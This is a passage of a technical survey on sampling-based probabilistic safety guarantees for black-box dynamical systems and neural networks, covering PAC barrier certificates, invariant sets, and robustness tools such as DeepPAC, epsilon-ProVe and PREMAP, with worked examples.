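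A tester can also have the program select the terms by adding a small penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients, with a weight fixed in advance. The program remains linear and typically sets many coefficients to exactly zero. Apart from ties, the number of runs that determine the solution is then at most the number of nonzero coefficients plus one for the margin. The wait-and-judge bound is tighter when fewer runs determine the solution. For example, if a tester fits the full quadratic in 101 inputs to 25,206 runs and only 20 coefficients are nonzero, the bound on the violation probability at β = 10⁻¹⁰ is about 0.3 percent. The simple rule would have required more than a million runs for a bound of 1 percent.

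## Systems that run over time or face random disturbances

Many systems run for minutes or hours, and wind, traffic or a fluctuating load can make two runs from the same starting state end differently. The scenario approach handles running time and disturbances by letting the tester sample them. Each random case can be a starting state, a moment in time, a disturbance or a combination of these, and the guarantee bounds the probability of failure over the kind of case sampled.

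### Scoring a run by its worst moment

The simplest approach is to score each run by its worst moment, as in the tank and aircraft examples. The static method then applies unchanged, with N as the number of runs, not the number of individual readings.

The guarantee covers only the thermometer's readings, and a thermometer that reports once a second can miss a brief spike. The guarantee also covers only the first hour. The second hour starts from whatever state the tank was in at the end of the first, and those states follow a different distribution from the one the tester sampled.

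If the heat load fluctuates at random during the run, the score depends on both the start x and the disturbance d. The tester draws a new x and d for each run and requires w(c, x_i) ≥ s(x_i, d_i). These constraints are still linear in the coefficients, so the theorem bounds the joint probability that a random start is certified and its run fails. A joint bound of 1 percent doesn't distinguish between 1 percent of the starts failing every time and every start failing once in a hundred runs.

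### Bounding the time spent unsafe

In 2020 Xue and colleagues proposed PAC model checking, which bounds how long a run is unsafe. For a single run, the tester draws M moments uniformly from the run's duration T, records the output at each, and fits a curve w(c, t) with the two-sided program. Each random case is a moment, so the theorem bounds the fraction of the run during which the output is more than ξ from the curve. The simple sample-size rule gives the required M.

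If the band from w − ξ to w + ξ never touches the unsafe values, the output is unsafe for a total time of at most εT. If the band touches them for a total time τ, the bound becomes εT + τ.

Their first example is a Van der Pol oscillator, a standard model of an oscillating nonlinear circuit. It starts from (1.4, 2.3), runs for 10 time units, and is unsafe whenever its first variable is 3 or more. A degree-6 polynomial in time has seven coefficients, and the margin is an eighth unknown. For ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻²⁰, the rule gives 200 × (46.05 + 8) moments, which rounds up to 10,811. The fitted margin was 0.33, and the whole band lay below 3. With confidence 1 − 10⁻²⁰, the oscillator therefore spends at most 0.1 time units out of 10 in the unsafe range. Xue and colleagues also compared the band with the simulated output at about a million evenly spaced moments, and the output never left the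 band.

A small share of time can still include a serious failure. One percent of the tank's hour is 36 seconds, and the guarantee would allow the contents to spend those seconds at 81 °C or at 300 °C, in one stretch or in many short bursts. Xue and colleagues suggest the method for systems that tolerate limited exposure to something harmful, such as a solar-powered vehicle that can cross a patch of shade but would drain its battery if it stayed there. The method does not suit collisions, because even a millisecond of contact counts as one. The worst-moment score is better for such specifications.

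The same program can cover several chosen runs at once. The readings of all the runs at one random moment count as a single case, so M doesn't grow with the number of runs. For two starts of the oscillator, a polynomial of degree 6 in time and both starting values has 84 coefficients. It needed 26,211 moments and gave a margin of 0.34. The starts don't have to be random, because the guarantee covers only those two.

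To cover a range of starts, the tester draws N starts at random and records each run at the same M moments. In the oscillator example, the starting values ranged from 1.25 to 1.55 and from 2.28 to 2.32, and Xue and colleagues used 125 starts and 207 moments. The margin was 0.38. They concluded, with high confidence, that at least half of the starts spend no more than 3 of the 10 time units in the unsafe range. In their simulations, all of 10,000 new starts stayed within the band at least 95 percent of the time, which is far better than the bound.

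### The flaw in the guarantee for all starts

The guarantee for a range of starts comes from the fourth theorem of the 2020 paper, whose proof has two stages. The first stage holds the sampled moments fixed and treats the starts as random cases. It shows that, with high confidence, all but a small share of starts stay within the band at every sampled moment. The second stage considers any start that does so. Adding its readings to the program doesn't change the solution, so the theorem for chosen runs, applied with the same moments, implies that the new run stays within the band nearly all the time.

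In December 2025 Wu and colleagues, a group that includes Xue, pointed out that using the same moments in both stages invalidates the guarantee. The theorem for chosen runs requires the moments to be independent of the start, but the first stage selects starts because they behave well at those moments. A run that leaves the band for a third of the interval can still pass if no sampled moment falls in that third. This is very unlikely for a start chosen in advance, but a range contains infinitely many starts, and the proof doesn't bound how many of them pass this way.

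The published conclusions still hold if the permitted share of bad starts rises by 0.001 and the chance of an unlucky sample rises to about 10⁻⁷. The second stage's guarantee is valid for any start chosen in advance, so the chance over the random moments is at most β that the run passes at every sampled moment but leaves the band for too much of the interval. The expected share of such starts is therefore also at most β. By Markov's inequality, the chance that their share exceeds 0.001 is at most 1,000β, which is 10⁻⁷ for the β of 10⁻¹⁰ used in the examples.

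### Separating bad states from bad luck

Wu and colleagues use Markov's inequality in a similar way for random disturbances. They consider systems that move in steps from a state x to a next state f(x, d), where d is a random disturbance. The tester knows neither f nor the distribution of d. The tester draws states from a safe region and observes the next state of each, but does not need to observe the disturbances.

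Let p(x) be the probability that the next step from x leaves the region. A joint bound of α on failures means that the average of p(x) over the region is at most α. If more than a share α₁ of the states had p(x) ≥ α₂, this average would exceed α₁α₂. So when α = α₁α₂, at most a share α₁ of the states have p(x) ≥ α₂. This argument uses the sample only once, for the joint bound, so it avoids the flaw in the 2020 proof.

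For a model with m coefficients, where m does not include the margin as it does elsewhere, the required number of steps is

N ≥ (2/(α₁α₂))( ln(1/β) + m + 1 ).

With α₁ = α₂ = 0.05, β = 10⁻⁶ and four coefficients, this gives 15,053 steps. At least 95 percent of the states then stay in the region at the next step with probability at least 95 percent. The same sample also gives a joint bound of 0.0025, so at most 1 percent of the states leave the region with probability 25 percent or more.

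The model in this method is a barrier function h, with signs opposite to those of the barrier certificates for hybrid systems. It is negative outside the safe region and non-negative inside, and it satisfies

h(f(x, d)) ≥ γh(x), where 0 < γ < 1.

If x is in the region, the right-hand side is at least zero, so the next state is in the region too. Wu and colleagues set h to −1 outside the region and to a polynomial with non-negative coefficients inside. A linear program then minimizes ξ, the margin by which the sampled steps fall short of the inequality. The certificate is valid only if ξ = 0.

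With this template, the program only checks for failures. If every sampled step ends inside the region, setting all coefficients to zero satisfies the constraints with ξ = 0, but if any step ends outside, ξ must be at least 1. The tester could therefore skip the program and use the formula for a series of clean test runs, which requires 5,520 steps instead of 15,053. The reduction is larger in higher dimensions because the template has 2ⁿ coefficients for n state variables. For a system with seven state variables, Wu and colleagues used 114,253 steps, when a clean series of 5,520 would have given the same guarantee.

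If a simulator can restart from the same state, the tester can try M disturbances at each sampled state. All M steps from x stay in the region with probability (1 − p(x))^M, so testing is likely to detect a state with even a modest failure rate. Wu and colleagues tested 3,764 states with 45 disturbances each and used Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on the gap between a sample average and the true mean, to conclude that about 95 percent of the states fail with probability at most 5 percent. The exact expression (1 − p(x))^M gives a much better figure, about 0.5 percent. The approach reduces the number of sampled states but not the number of simulated steps, which here is 3,764 × 45 = 169,380.

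### Systems that sometimes fail

A certificate that allows no failures is useless for a system that some disturbances do push out of the region. For these systems Wu and colleagues use a stochastic barrier function, which is non-negative inside the region and equal to 1 outside. Its average value after one step may exceed its current value by at most λ. Since h is 1 outside the region, the chance of leaving is at most the average next value of h, so

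P( next state is in the region ) ≥ 1 − h(x) − λ.

This bound varies from state to state. The linear program estimates the average next value from M disturbances at each sampled state and adds a small allowance for sampling error.

They tried the methods on nine systems with two to seven state variables. The stricter certificates succeeded on five of them, because no sampled step left the region, and failed on the other four. For those five systems, the stochastic barrier was essentially zero, and the bound of 0.99 was just 1 minus the allowance of 0.01.

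One of those four was a predator–prey model with a strong random term and a safe region that was a disk of radius 1. The table compares the sampled barrier with a barrier computed from the known equations and disturbance distribution, and with the share of a million simulated steps that stayed in the disk.

| State | Bound from samples | Bound from known equations | Simulated share |
|---|---|---|---|
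| (−0.80, −0.50) | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| (−0.80, 0.59) | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.69 |
| (0.10, 0.84) | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| (−0.01, −0.10) | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Near the edge, the sampled barrier did much better even though it used less information. Wu and colleagues think this is because its template can jump to 1 at the edge of the disk, whereas the other method used a single polynomial inside and outside the disk. But the sampled bound may be wrong at about 5 percent of states, while the bound from known equations holds at every state. For a seven-variable weather model, the sampled bound averaged only 0.49.

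Two further tests of the methods used CARLA, a driving simulator. In the first, the simulator's built-in controller was meant to hold a car near 40 km/h, and the safe range was 20 to 60 km/h. All three methods succeeded, and the stochastic barrier gave a bound of about 0.98 at every speed. In the second, a controller trained by reinforcement learning drove a car behind another whose speed varied randomly between 45 and 75 km/h. The gap had to stay between 5 and 15 meters and the difference in speed within 20 km/h. The stricter methods failed, and the bound from the stochastic barrier averaged 0.84.

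### Finding a set that the system stays in

Even if the whole region isn't safe, part of it may be. A system that starts in an invariant set never leaves it. In April 2025, Wu and colleagues proposed a way to find approximate invariant sets for black-box systems that have no random disturbances.

The method again uses a barrier function h that is negative outside the region and satisfies h(f(x)) ≥ γh(x), but h may now take either sign inside the region. S is the set of states with h(x) ≥ 0. The two linear programs described earlier find h and then enlarge S. As before, the joint bound ε must be divided by the size of the set, P(S), so at most a fraction ε/P(S) of the states in S leave S at the next step.

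The table gives their results for a system with two state variables, using a polynomial of degree 12 and β = 10⁻²⁰.

| ε | Sampled states | Share of the region in S | Share of S that may leave in one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 921 | 66% | 45% |
| 0.1 | 2,762 | 62% | 16% |
| 0.05 | 5,523 | 56% | 8.9% |
| 0.01 | 27,611 | 54% | 1.9% |

In simulation, the system stayed safe for 500 steps when started from 59 percent of the region. The first two sets are larger than that, so they must contain states from which the system eventually leaves the region. Such states make up at least 11 percent of the set for ε = 0.3. The set for ε = 0.01 lies entirely within the simulated safe set and covers about nine-tenths of it.

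Many systems also have a controller that chooses an input u at each step. A controlled invariant set needs only one input per state that keeps the system in the set. The condition becomes

max over u of h(f(x, u)) ≥ γh(x),

which is not convex in the coefficients of h. Wu and colleagues replace the maximum with a weighted average over a grid of inputs. An average can never exceed the maximum, so the new condition implies the old one, and it is linear in the coefficients.

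They find good weights by fitting h repeatedly. The first fit weights all inputs equally. Each later fit gives extra weight to the input that was best under the previous h and spreads the remaining weight evenly. They learn the weights on one batch of states and solve the final program on a fresh batch, so the scenario theorem still applies.

For a system with two state variables and nine candidate inputs, the first fitted set covered 8 percent of the region. Later rounds raised this to 69 percent when half the weight went to the best input and the other half was spread evenly, but to only 55 percent when all the weight went to the best input. In the earlier 12-dimensional Lorenz example, the lower bound on the share of states in the set that have a suitable input was 98.7 percent. Each state required eight simulated steps, one per candidate input, so the two batches took about 442,000 steps.

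The guarantee is only that a suitable input exists. To find it, an operator has to predict where each candidate input would lead the system, which requires a simulator or some other model fast enough to use during operation.

On a six-variable system without control, the method took 18.7 seconds to find a set covering 38 percent of the region. The largest invariant set covers an estimated 41 percent, based on simulation. Two methods that use the system's equations gave no result within an hour.

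Wu and colleagues also describe two data-driven methods from 2020. Wang and Jungers approximated invariant sets by repeatedly discarding states that leave the set, then fitted a classifier to the remaining states. The classifier has no guarantee of its own. Korda gave guarantees for the largest invariant set, but the sample size depended on the dimension and Lipschitz constants.

### Repeating a one-step guarantee

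Both papers recommend reapplying the one-step guarantee at every step while the system runs. This is a problem because the guarantee measures bad states by their share of the region, and a running system does not visit all parts of the region equally often. Wu and colleagues reply that safety depends on where the state is, not on how often the system goes there.

This is true of each state separately, because a state's failure rate is the same however the system got there. But the chance that a run fails also depends on how often it reaches states with high failure rates, which the one-step guarantee doesn't limit.

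For example, the region could be the interval from 0 to 1, with each step moving the state 10 percent closer to the center. If the state is within 0.005 of the center, however, the next step takes it out of the region. This central strip fills 1 percent of the interval, so 99 percent of the states are safe for one step. But every run eventually enters the strip and leaves the region within 45 steps.

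A one-step bound can be applied repeatedly if there is a limit on how strongly the system concentrates its states. If no part of the region ever receives more than K times its reference probability, a joint one-step bound of ε gives a failure probability of at most Kε at each step and at most TKε over T steps. In the example, the density near the center grows about a hundredfold in 44 steps, which raises a 1 percent bound to about 100 percent and makes it useless. For a black box, K is usually unknown. A tester who knows how long the system will operate can avoid needing K by simulating complete runs and scoring each by its worst moment.

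In *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, published in March 2026, several of the same researchers acknowledge that a one-step guarantee for each state separately does not directly extend to several steps of the actual random trajectory.

### Guarantees for a fixed number of steps

The solution is to assume more about the system. The function f must be known and continuous, and only the distribution of the disturbances is unknown. A drone with a good flight model in unpredictable wind would fit. The tester samples M disturbances but no states, and requires the barrier condition to hold at every state in the region for each sampled disturbance.

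Each random case is now a disturbance d, and the constraint is that h(f(x, d)) ≥ γh(x) for all x in the region. If h is linear in its m coefficients, the constraint is still convex, so the scenario theorem applies and the simple rule gives the required M.

With confidence 1 − β, a new disturbance has probability at most ε of breaking the condition somewhere in the region. A disturbance that doesn't break it sends every state in S = {x : h(x) > 0} to a state in S. If the disturbances at different steps are independent, the system therefore stays in S for k steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^k from every starting state in S.

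This avoids the problem of uneven visits because the exceptions are disturbances, not states. The system can return to the same part of S at every step without increasing its risk.

The bound on the probability of staying safe weakens as the number of steps k grows. With ε = 0.01, it is 90 percent for 10 steps and 37 percent for 100. For a barrier with 15 coefficients and β = 10⁻⁶, achieving ε = 0.01 requires 5,764 disturbance samples. Guaranteeing 99 percent safety over 100 steps with the same barrier and β requires ε of about 0.0001 and about 573,000 samples.

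For polynomial systems, the researchers solve these programs with sum-of-squares methods, which prove that a polynomial is non-negative by writing it as a sum of squares. They warn that S may be very small or empty, because the barrier must hold for every sampled disturbance, however rare.

A stochastic barrier is less strict, but for general systems it gives only a one-step guarantee at each state separately. The exception is systems that are linear within each of several zones and have additive disturbances. If the barrier is also linear in each zone, the only unknown is the average disturbance, which is the same at every state. The guarantee then holds for all states at once and extends to k steps, with probability at least 1 − kλ − h(x).

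### Guarantees for all future time

No fixed ε > 0 gives a useful bound for all time, because (1 − ε)^k tends to zero as k grows. Wu, Ong and Xue use a different argument in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (November 2026). They again assume that f is known and continuous and that the disturbances are independent. They also assume that the disturbances come from a known, closed and bounded set D, and that every neighborhood of every point in D has positive probability.

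Under these assumptions, they prove that the system has a positive chance of staying safe forever from at least one starting state if and only if the safe region contains a robust invariant set, which is a nonempty set that the system, once inside, never leaves under any disturbances from D.

One direction is immediate, because a system that starts in a robust invariant set stays safe forever. For the other, suppose no such set exists. Then from every state in the region, some finite sequence of disturbances drives the system out. Since f is continuous, all sufficiently similar sequences also drive it out, and together they have positive probability. Because the region is closed and bounded, there are a number of steps K and a probability q > 0 such that, from any state in the region, the system leaves within K steps with probability at least q. The probability that it stays in the region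 for jK steps is therefore at most (1 − q)^j, which tends to zero as j grows.

The theorem splits the problem into two parts. Wu and colleagues first use a barrier function to compute a robust invariant set, which requires D but not the distribution. They then use sampled disturbances to find initial states from which, with probability at least 1 − ε, the system reaches that set within a fixed number of steps without first leaving the safe region. The system stays safe once it reaches the invariant set, so the sampling error affects only the steps before that. They carry out both parts for polynomial systems using semidefinite programming.

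In a one-dimensional example, the next state is x²/2 + d, where d is between −0.25 and 0.25, and the safe region runs from −2 to 2. The states with |x| ≤ 1.707 form a robust invariant set, because the largest next state from any of them is 1.707²/2 + 0.25, which is 1.707. From x = 1.8, the next state is 1.62 + d, which lies in that set when d is at most 0.087. If d is uniform, this happens with probability 67 percent, so a system that starts at 1.8 stays safe forever with at least that probability. A tester who doesn't know the distribution would have to estimate the 67 percent from samples, but the invariant set would be the same.

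This plan requires the set D to be bounded. If each step adds Gaussian noise, which has no upper limit, every state in a bounded region has at least some fixed chance of leaving at the next step. The region therefore contains no robust invariant set, and the system eventually leaves it with probability 1.

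## Safe input sets for neural networks

A trained image classifier is a simpler black box than a system that runs over time, because it answers in a single step and always gives the same answer for the same image. The difficulty is the number of inputs, since every pixel counts as one. Li and colleagues adapted the scenario approach to classifiers in a tool called DeepPAC, which they described in 2021 and published in 2022.

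### The gap between two labels

A classifier computes one number for each label and picks the label with the highest number. If f_ℓ(x) is the number for the correct label ℓ and f_i(x) is the number for a rival label i, the gap

s_i(x) = f_i(x) − f_ℓ(x)

is negative as long as the correct label is ahead. The safety score s(x) is the largest gap over all rivals. Li and colleagues count a tie as a failure, so a correct answer requires a score strictly below zero.

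The input region is a small box around one image, containing every image whose pixels each differ from the original by at most a radius r. Pixel brightness runs from 0 to 255, so with r = 4 each pixel can be up to four levels lighter or darker. A network is locally robust if it labels every image in the box correctly. Deciding exactly whether a network is locally robust is NP-complete, and exact tools can do it only for very small networks.

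### Sampling, fitting and checking

DeepPAC has three stages:

1. Draw random images from the box, run the classifier on each, and record the gaps.
2. Fit an affine function w_i to each gap, using the two-sided linear program with one margin ξ for all the labels.
3. Find the highest value of each w_i over the box. The box passes if every one of these values is still negative after adding ξ.

Li and colleagues chose affine functions because a network's outputs change almost linearly within a small box. This also makes the last stage easy. If c₁, …, c_n are the pixel coefficients of w_i, its highest value over a box centered on the image x̂ is

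w_i(x̂) + r( |c₁| + … + |c_n| ).

The function reaches this value at the corner where every pixel with a positive coefficient is r levels lighter and every other pixel is r levels darker.

The worked example is a tiny network with two labels and two inputs, each between −1 and 1. For ε = 0.01 and β = 0.001, the simple rule requires 2,182 samples. The fitted model is −22.41 + 2.80x₁ − 9.10x₂, with a margin of 9.82. The model's highest value in this box is −10.51, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1. Adding the margin gives −0.69, so the box passes.

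When a box fails, the corner where the model peaks is a good candidate for a mislabeled image, and one run can test it. Li and colleagues tried this on Baidu's cloud service for image recognition, which returned only labels and scores. For a photograph of a dandelion and a radius of 5, the box failed after 49,600 samples, and the service labeled the candidate image "sky".

DeepPAC only passes or fails a whole box, but a box that fails can still contain a useful certified set, which consists of the images where w_i + ξ is negative for every rival label. A tester could compute this set from the same fit.

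### What the affine model adds

Li and colleagues call a network PAC-model robust on a box if some model w, accurate to within ξ in the PAC sense, satisfies w_i(x) + ξ < 0 for every rival label i and every x in the box. Ordinary PAC robustness requires only that, with confidence 1 − β, the network correctly labels at least a fraction 1 − ε of the box.

PAC-model robustness implies PAC robustness. The proof applies the earlier argument about certified sets to a set that fills the whole box. If the network mislabels an image x, then s_i(x) ≥ 0 for some rival i, while w_i(x) + ξ < 0, so x violates one of the program's constraints. The theorem bounds the share of such images by ε.

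The converse is false, and for images the two radii can differ greatly. Suppose a classifier assigns one of two labels to images of 784 pixels, and its gap is affine. The gap is −10 at the original image and rises by 0.002 for each level of brightness added to a pixel. At the worst corner, the gap rises by 784 × 0.002 = 1.568 per level of radius, so the network is locally robust up to a radius of about 6.4. In a random image from the box, some pixels are lighter and others darker, so their effects mostly cancel, and the standard deviation of the change in the gap is only about 0.032 per level of radius. The network therefore stays PAC robust at ε = 0.01 up to a radius of about 133, ignoring the limits of the brightness scale.

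Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. A purely statistical test in effect fits a constant template, which has no slope to extrapolate. DeepPAC would recover the slope from the small changes in the samples and extrapolate to the corner, giving 6.4.

The theorem doesn't cover this extrapolation. If the network isn't exactly affine, the margin reflects errors at random images, which almost never come near a corner. In the example, fewer than one random image in a million reaches a tenth of the largest possible change. PAC-model robustness therefore guarantees nothing more about the network itself than PAC robustness does, and nothing about deliberately chosen images, so the case for it rests on experiments.

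### Fewer unknowns for larger images

Fitting every coefficient at once is impractical even for small images. DeepPAC fits each rival label separately, which replaces one large program with several smaller ones. The error levels of separate fits would add up, so DeepPAC then uses the two-step fit to find one margin for all the labels. At ε = 0.01 and β = 0.001, the fresh sample must contain 1,582 images, however many pixels they have.

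Each separate fit still has a coefficient for every pixel. Li and colleagues therefore estimate all the coefficients roughly from a pilot sample, then refit only the largest on a second sample and leave the rest unchanged. They call this focused learning. Under the simple rule, a second sample of 8,000 images is enough to refit 32 coefficients.

Photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled pictures, have 150,528 inputs each at 224 × 224 pixels in three colors, so DeepPAC fits its model in stages. It first divides the picture into 1,024 cells of 7 × 7 pixels and gives all the pixels of one color in a cell the same coefficient, which leaves 3,072 pixel coefficients. After fitting this coarse model, it splits the quarter of the cells with the largest coefficients into four cells each and fits again, holding the other cells' coefficients fixed. The next round therefore has about as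 many unknowns as the first. Six rounds use 20,000 samples each, and the whole procedure uses 121,600. A full affine model of a single gap would need about 30 million samples under the simple rule.

With 1,000 labels, even fitting each gap separately takes too many fits, so DeepPAC fits only the largest gap, which is the safety score. An affine model fits this score less well than it fits the individual gaps, because the maximum of several nearly affine functions has kinks.

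### Results on 20 networks

Li and colleagues tested 12 networks for MNIST (handwritten digits), six for CIFAR-10 (small color photographs) and two for ImageNet. They compared DeepPAC with PROVERO, which checks PAC robustness by statistical hypothesis testing, and with ERAN, a formal verifier that computes guaranteed bounds from the weights. They also ran PGD, a standard attack that follows the gradient to look for an image that the network mislabels. The true robust radius lies between the largest radius that ERAN can prove and the smallest at which PGD succeeds.

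On the MNIST networks, with ε = 0.01 and β = 0.001 for both tools, DeepPAC's radius mostly fell between these two limits. PROVERO's radius was above 100 in most cases, larger than the limit from PGD. PROVERO's answers may still be correct, because PAC robustness is a weak requirement when an image has hundreds of pixels. A box can contain mislabeled images and still be PAC robust, as in the example with equal coefficients.

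On three CIFAR-10 networks, ERAN had trouble proving robustness at radii of 4 or more. The share of images that PROVERO judged robust hardly changed as the radius grew from 2 to 8, and it stayed above the upper limit from PGD. DeepPAC's share again lay between ERAN's and PGD's.

Raising DeepPAC's permitted error ε from 0.01 to 0.1 changed the radius by at most one brightness level in tests on five images and three larger CIFAR-10 networks. The radius thus seems to depend mainly on the slopes of the affine model and only slightly on the statistical guarantee. Cutting the pilot sample from 20,000 images to 5,000 lowered the radius by up to three levels, probably because random errors in the coefficients tend to increase the sum of their absolute values.

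The radius also tended to be smaller when the network's prediction was less certain. On the four MNIST networks trained to resist attacks, the correlation between the radius and DeepGini, an index of prediction uncertainty, ranged from −0.65 to −0.74. Computing DeepGini takes a single run of the network, so a tester could use it to choose which images to examine first.

For ImageNet, Li and colleagues used a radius of 4 and two ResNet50 networks, which had about 25.6 million parameters each and were also trained to resist attacks.

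| Labels | Network | Boxes passed | Average time per box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | ResNet50a | 30 of 50 | 1,752 s |
| 10 | ResNet50b | 29 of 50 | 1,747 s |
| 1,000 | ResNet50a | 10 of 50 | 782 s |
| 1,000 | ResNet50b | 6 of 50 | 778 s |

In the ten-label test, PGD found only one mislabeled image for each network, so the status of most of the failed boxes is unknown.

For the ImageNet networks, PROVERO needed an average of 737,297 samples and 2,209 seconds per case on VGG16, and slightly less on VGG19. It ran on a faster graphics card than DeepPAC. The comparison with DeepPAC's 121,600 samples is only approximate because that figure is for the ResNet50 networks.

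The ResNet50s were large for verification research at the time. ERAN's fastest version took about 17 minutes per image on a CIFAR-10 network with 11 million parameters. The ResNet50s are small by today's standards, but DeepPAC's sample size doesn't grow with the size of the network.

### A network as the model of a driving system

Researchers later extended the method to Interfuser, a self-driving system, in the CARLA simulator. Each input is a traffic scene described by 12 numbers, such as the speed of the car ahead and the height of the sun. The output of interest is the smallest distance between the self-driving car and any other road user during the run, and this distance must be at least 0.2 meters.

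An affine model is too crude for such a wide range of scenes, so the researchers trained a small neural network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons each. With the trained weights fixed, the margin is the only unknown, as in the two-step fit. The network is small enough for a solver to then check whether its predicted distance minus the margin stays at or above 0.2 meters throughout the region. The driving system itself is far too complicated for such a check.

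If the model isn't accurate enough, the researchers add training scenes, including some near its worst errors and some where its predictions are most extreme. Because these scenes are chosen deliberately, they cannot count toward the sample for the margin. If the check still fails, the researchers cut the region in half along the most influential input and start again in each half.

The researchers tested five kinds of scene, four of them at two locations, for a total of nine cases, with ε = 0.01 and β = 0.001. Two cases passed over the whole region and two over part of it. In a fifth case, no sampled run violated the distance limit, but the margin was too wide for the case to pass. In the other four, they found runs that violated the limit.

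The wide margins helped reveal a fault in Interfuser. In one emergency-braking case, the margin was 8.21 meters over the whole region and 1.32 meters for scenes with a high sun. The researchers looked into such cases and found that Interfuser sometimes stopped in the middle of the road because of a red light at a distant junction. In another case, it braked for a red light that did not exist. Ordinary safety tests are unlikely to catch this fault, because a car that stops too often looks safer.

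*SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues, 2024) uses a scenario program with a single unknown. The tester specifies a set that should contain a network's outputs, and the program finds how far to expand or shrink that set so that it just contains every sampled output. To cover 99.9 percent of outputs at β = 0.001, its toolbox uses 12,510 samples, although the exact binomial tail requires only 6,905.

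The toolbox can also estimate the distribution of distances from the set's edge to within 0.1 percentage points, which takes 3,800,452 samples. On a small network with extremely variable inputs, this method shrank a disk's radius from 20,000 to about 770. The scenario program shrank it only to about 16,200, because the disk had to contain even the rarest sampled outputs. The smaller disk has a slightly weaker guarantee of 99.8 percent, since the estimate may be off by 0.1 points. Both disks describe the outputs and do not identify safe inputs.

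### Safe boxes from samples

Several newer methods map the safe part of a network's input region or certify a whole box, and they differ mainly in how much they use the network's weights. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* presents ε-ProVe, which needs only the network's outputs. PREMAP, by Zhang and colleagues, uses the weights. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) presents PT-LiRPA, which combines weights and samples.

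| Method | What it uses | What it returns | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPAC | sampled outputs | pass or fail for a box | at most a share ε of a passed box is unsafe, with confidence 1 − β |
| ε-ProVe | sampled outputs | many boxes | at most a chosen share of each safe box is unsafe, with a chosen confidence |
| PREMAP | weights | many polytopes | every input in them is safe |
| PT-LiRPA | weights and sampled neuron values | pass or fail for a box | a passed box is safe with a chosen confidence, under assumptions about rare values |

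ε-ProVe draws n random inputs from a box and runs the network on them. If all the outputs are safe, it declares the box safe, and if all are unsafe, it declares the box unsafe. Otherwise it cuts the box in half and repeats the test on each half, down to a minimum side length, which is the ε in its name.

The guarantee applies the formula for a series of clean test runs to each box. With n = 3,500, a box that is more than 0.5 percent unsafe passes with a probability of at most 0.995³⁵⁰⁰, or about 2.4 × 10⁻⁸. The published theorem counts only the boxes in the final list. It should also include the boxes that the algorithm examines and later splits, because every examined box has its own chance of passing wrongly. The correction matters little in practice because even 40,000 examined boxes would keep the total chance of a wrong pass below 0.1 percent.

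Each box has its own bound, so an error level does not have to be divided by the size of the certified set, as it does in a scenario program. An operator who uses only one of the boxes still has the 0.5 percent guarantee.

| Network | Safe boxes | Share of region covered | Safe share of region | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| two inputs, first model | 335 | 78.5% | 79.1% | 0.4 s |
| two inputs, second model | 251 | 43.7% | 44.5% | 0.3 s |
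| robot navigation, 22 inputs | 545 | 64.7% | 67.6% | 60.6 s |
| aircraft collision avoidance | 2,462 | 97.5% | 99.3% | 26.9 s |

An exact method took more than three hours to compute the safe share for each of the two-input models. The other two safe shares are estimates from a million random inputs. For two more networks, ε-ProVe classified the whole region as safe in 0.4 seconds, and a formal verifier confirmed both results.

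The theorem also guarantees that the boxes cover a certain fraction of the safe set, but at these settings the guarantee applies only if the smallest permitted box fills more than 0.5 percent of the region. The 335 boxes for the first model average 0.23 percent each, so the theorem does not guarantee the excellent coverage measured for that model.

Splitting becomes hopeless for images. Cutting a 784-pixel box in half once along every side would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes.

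### Strict under-approximations from the weights

PREMAP searches for the same kind of set as a scenario program with an affine template, but it proves its bounds instead of estimating them. For each incorrect label i, it computes a linear lower bound, valid throughout the region, on f_ℓ(x) − f_i(x), the correct label's score minus that of label i. No incorrect label scores higher than the correct one wherever all these bounds are at least zero, and the inputs that meet this condition form a polytope, a shape with flat sides.

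PREMAP derives the linear functions by bounding each neuron's output. A common type of neuron, the ReLU, outputs its input h if h is positive and zero otherwise. If h lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the output lies on or below the line from (l, 0) to (u, u), and on or above the line αh for any α between 0 and 1. PREMAP carries these bounds backward through the layers until it has a bound in terms of the network's inputs.

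A single polytope is usually too small. In the parking network, where the first lot is the unit square, one of the initial bounds limits the polytope to points with x₂ ≥ 4.12x₁ − 2.98. This leaves out (0.9, 0.5), although it is well inside the square. PREMAP therefore splits the region, either at a value of one input or by whether a chosen neuron is on or off, and computes a new polytope for each piece. It also adjusts α to enlarge the polytopes. PREMAP uses random samples to guide these choices and estimate volumes, but the proof of safety doesn't depend on the samples.

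For the four parking lots, Zhang and colleagues covered 92 to 96 percent of the correct inputs with three or four polytopes each, in about a second. An exact method took about 53 minutes per lot and used 13 polytopes on average. For three larger control networks, which balance a pole, land a spacecraft and bring an aircraft into formation, covering 75 percent required between 18 and 677 polytopes and took up to ten minutes.

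They also aimed for 75 percent coverage on an MNIST classifier with six layers of 100 neurons. The radius is a fraction of the full brightness range, so 0.06 is about 15 levels.

| Radius | Polytopes | Share of correctly labeled images covered | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 2 | 100% | 3 s |
| 0.07 | 40 | 76% | 29 s |
| 0.08 | 290 | 75% | 218 s |
| 0.09 | 563 | 75% | 366 s |

When a few pixels could take any value, the method covered the whole region for a 3 × 3 patch at the center of the image, but only 43 percent for a 4 × 4 patch, even with 678 polytopes.

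As with the PAC barrier certificates, every certified input is safe and only the coverage is an estimate. In one MNIST test with a radius of 0.04, α,β-CROWN, a leading formal verifier, had not reached a result after 267 seconds. PREMAP took 3 seconds to find two polytopes with an estimated coverage of 100 percent. This does not prove that the whole box is safe, because a part of it too small for sampling to detect could lie outside both polytopes.

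### Sampling inside the network

Bounds like PREMAP's become loose when the range computed for a neuron's input is wider than necessary. Marzari and colleagues illustrate this with a small network in which one second-layer neuron can receive at most 20. Interval arithmetic gives a limit of 32 because it treats the neuron's incoming signals as if they could all peak together. The largest value in 10,000 random runs was 19.91.

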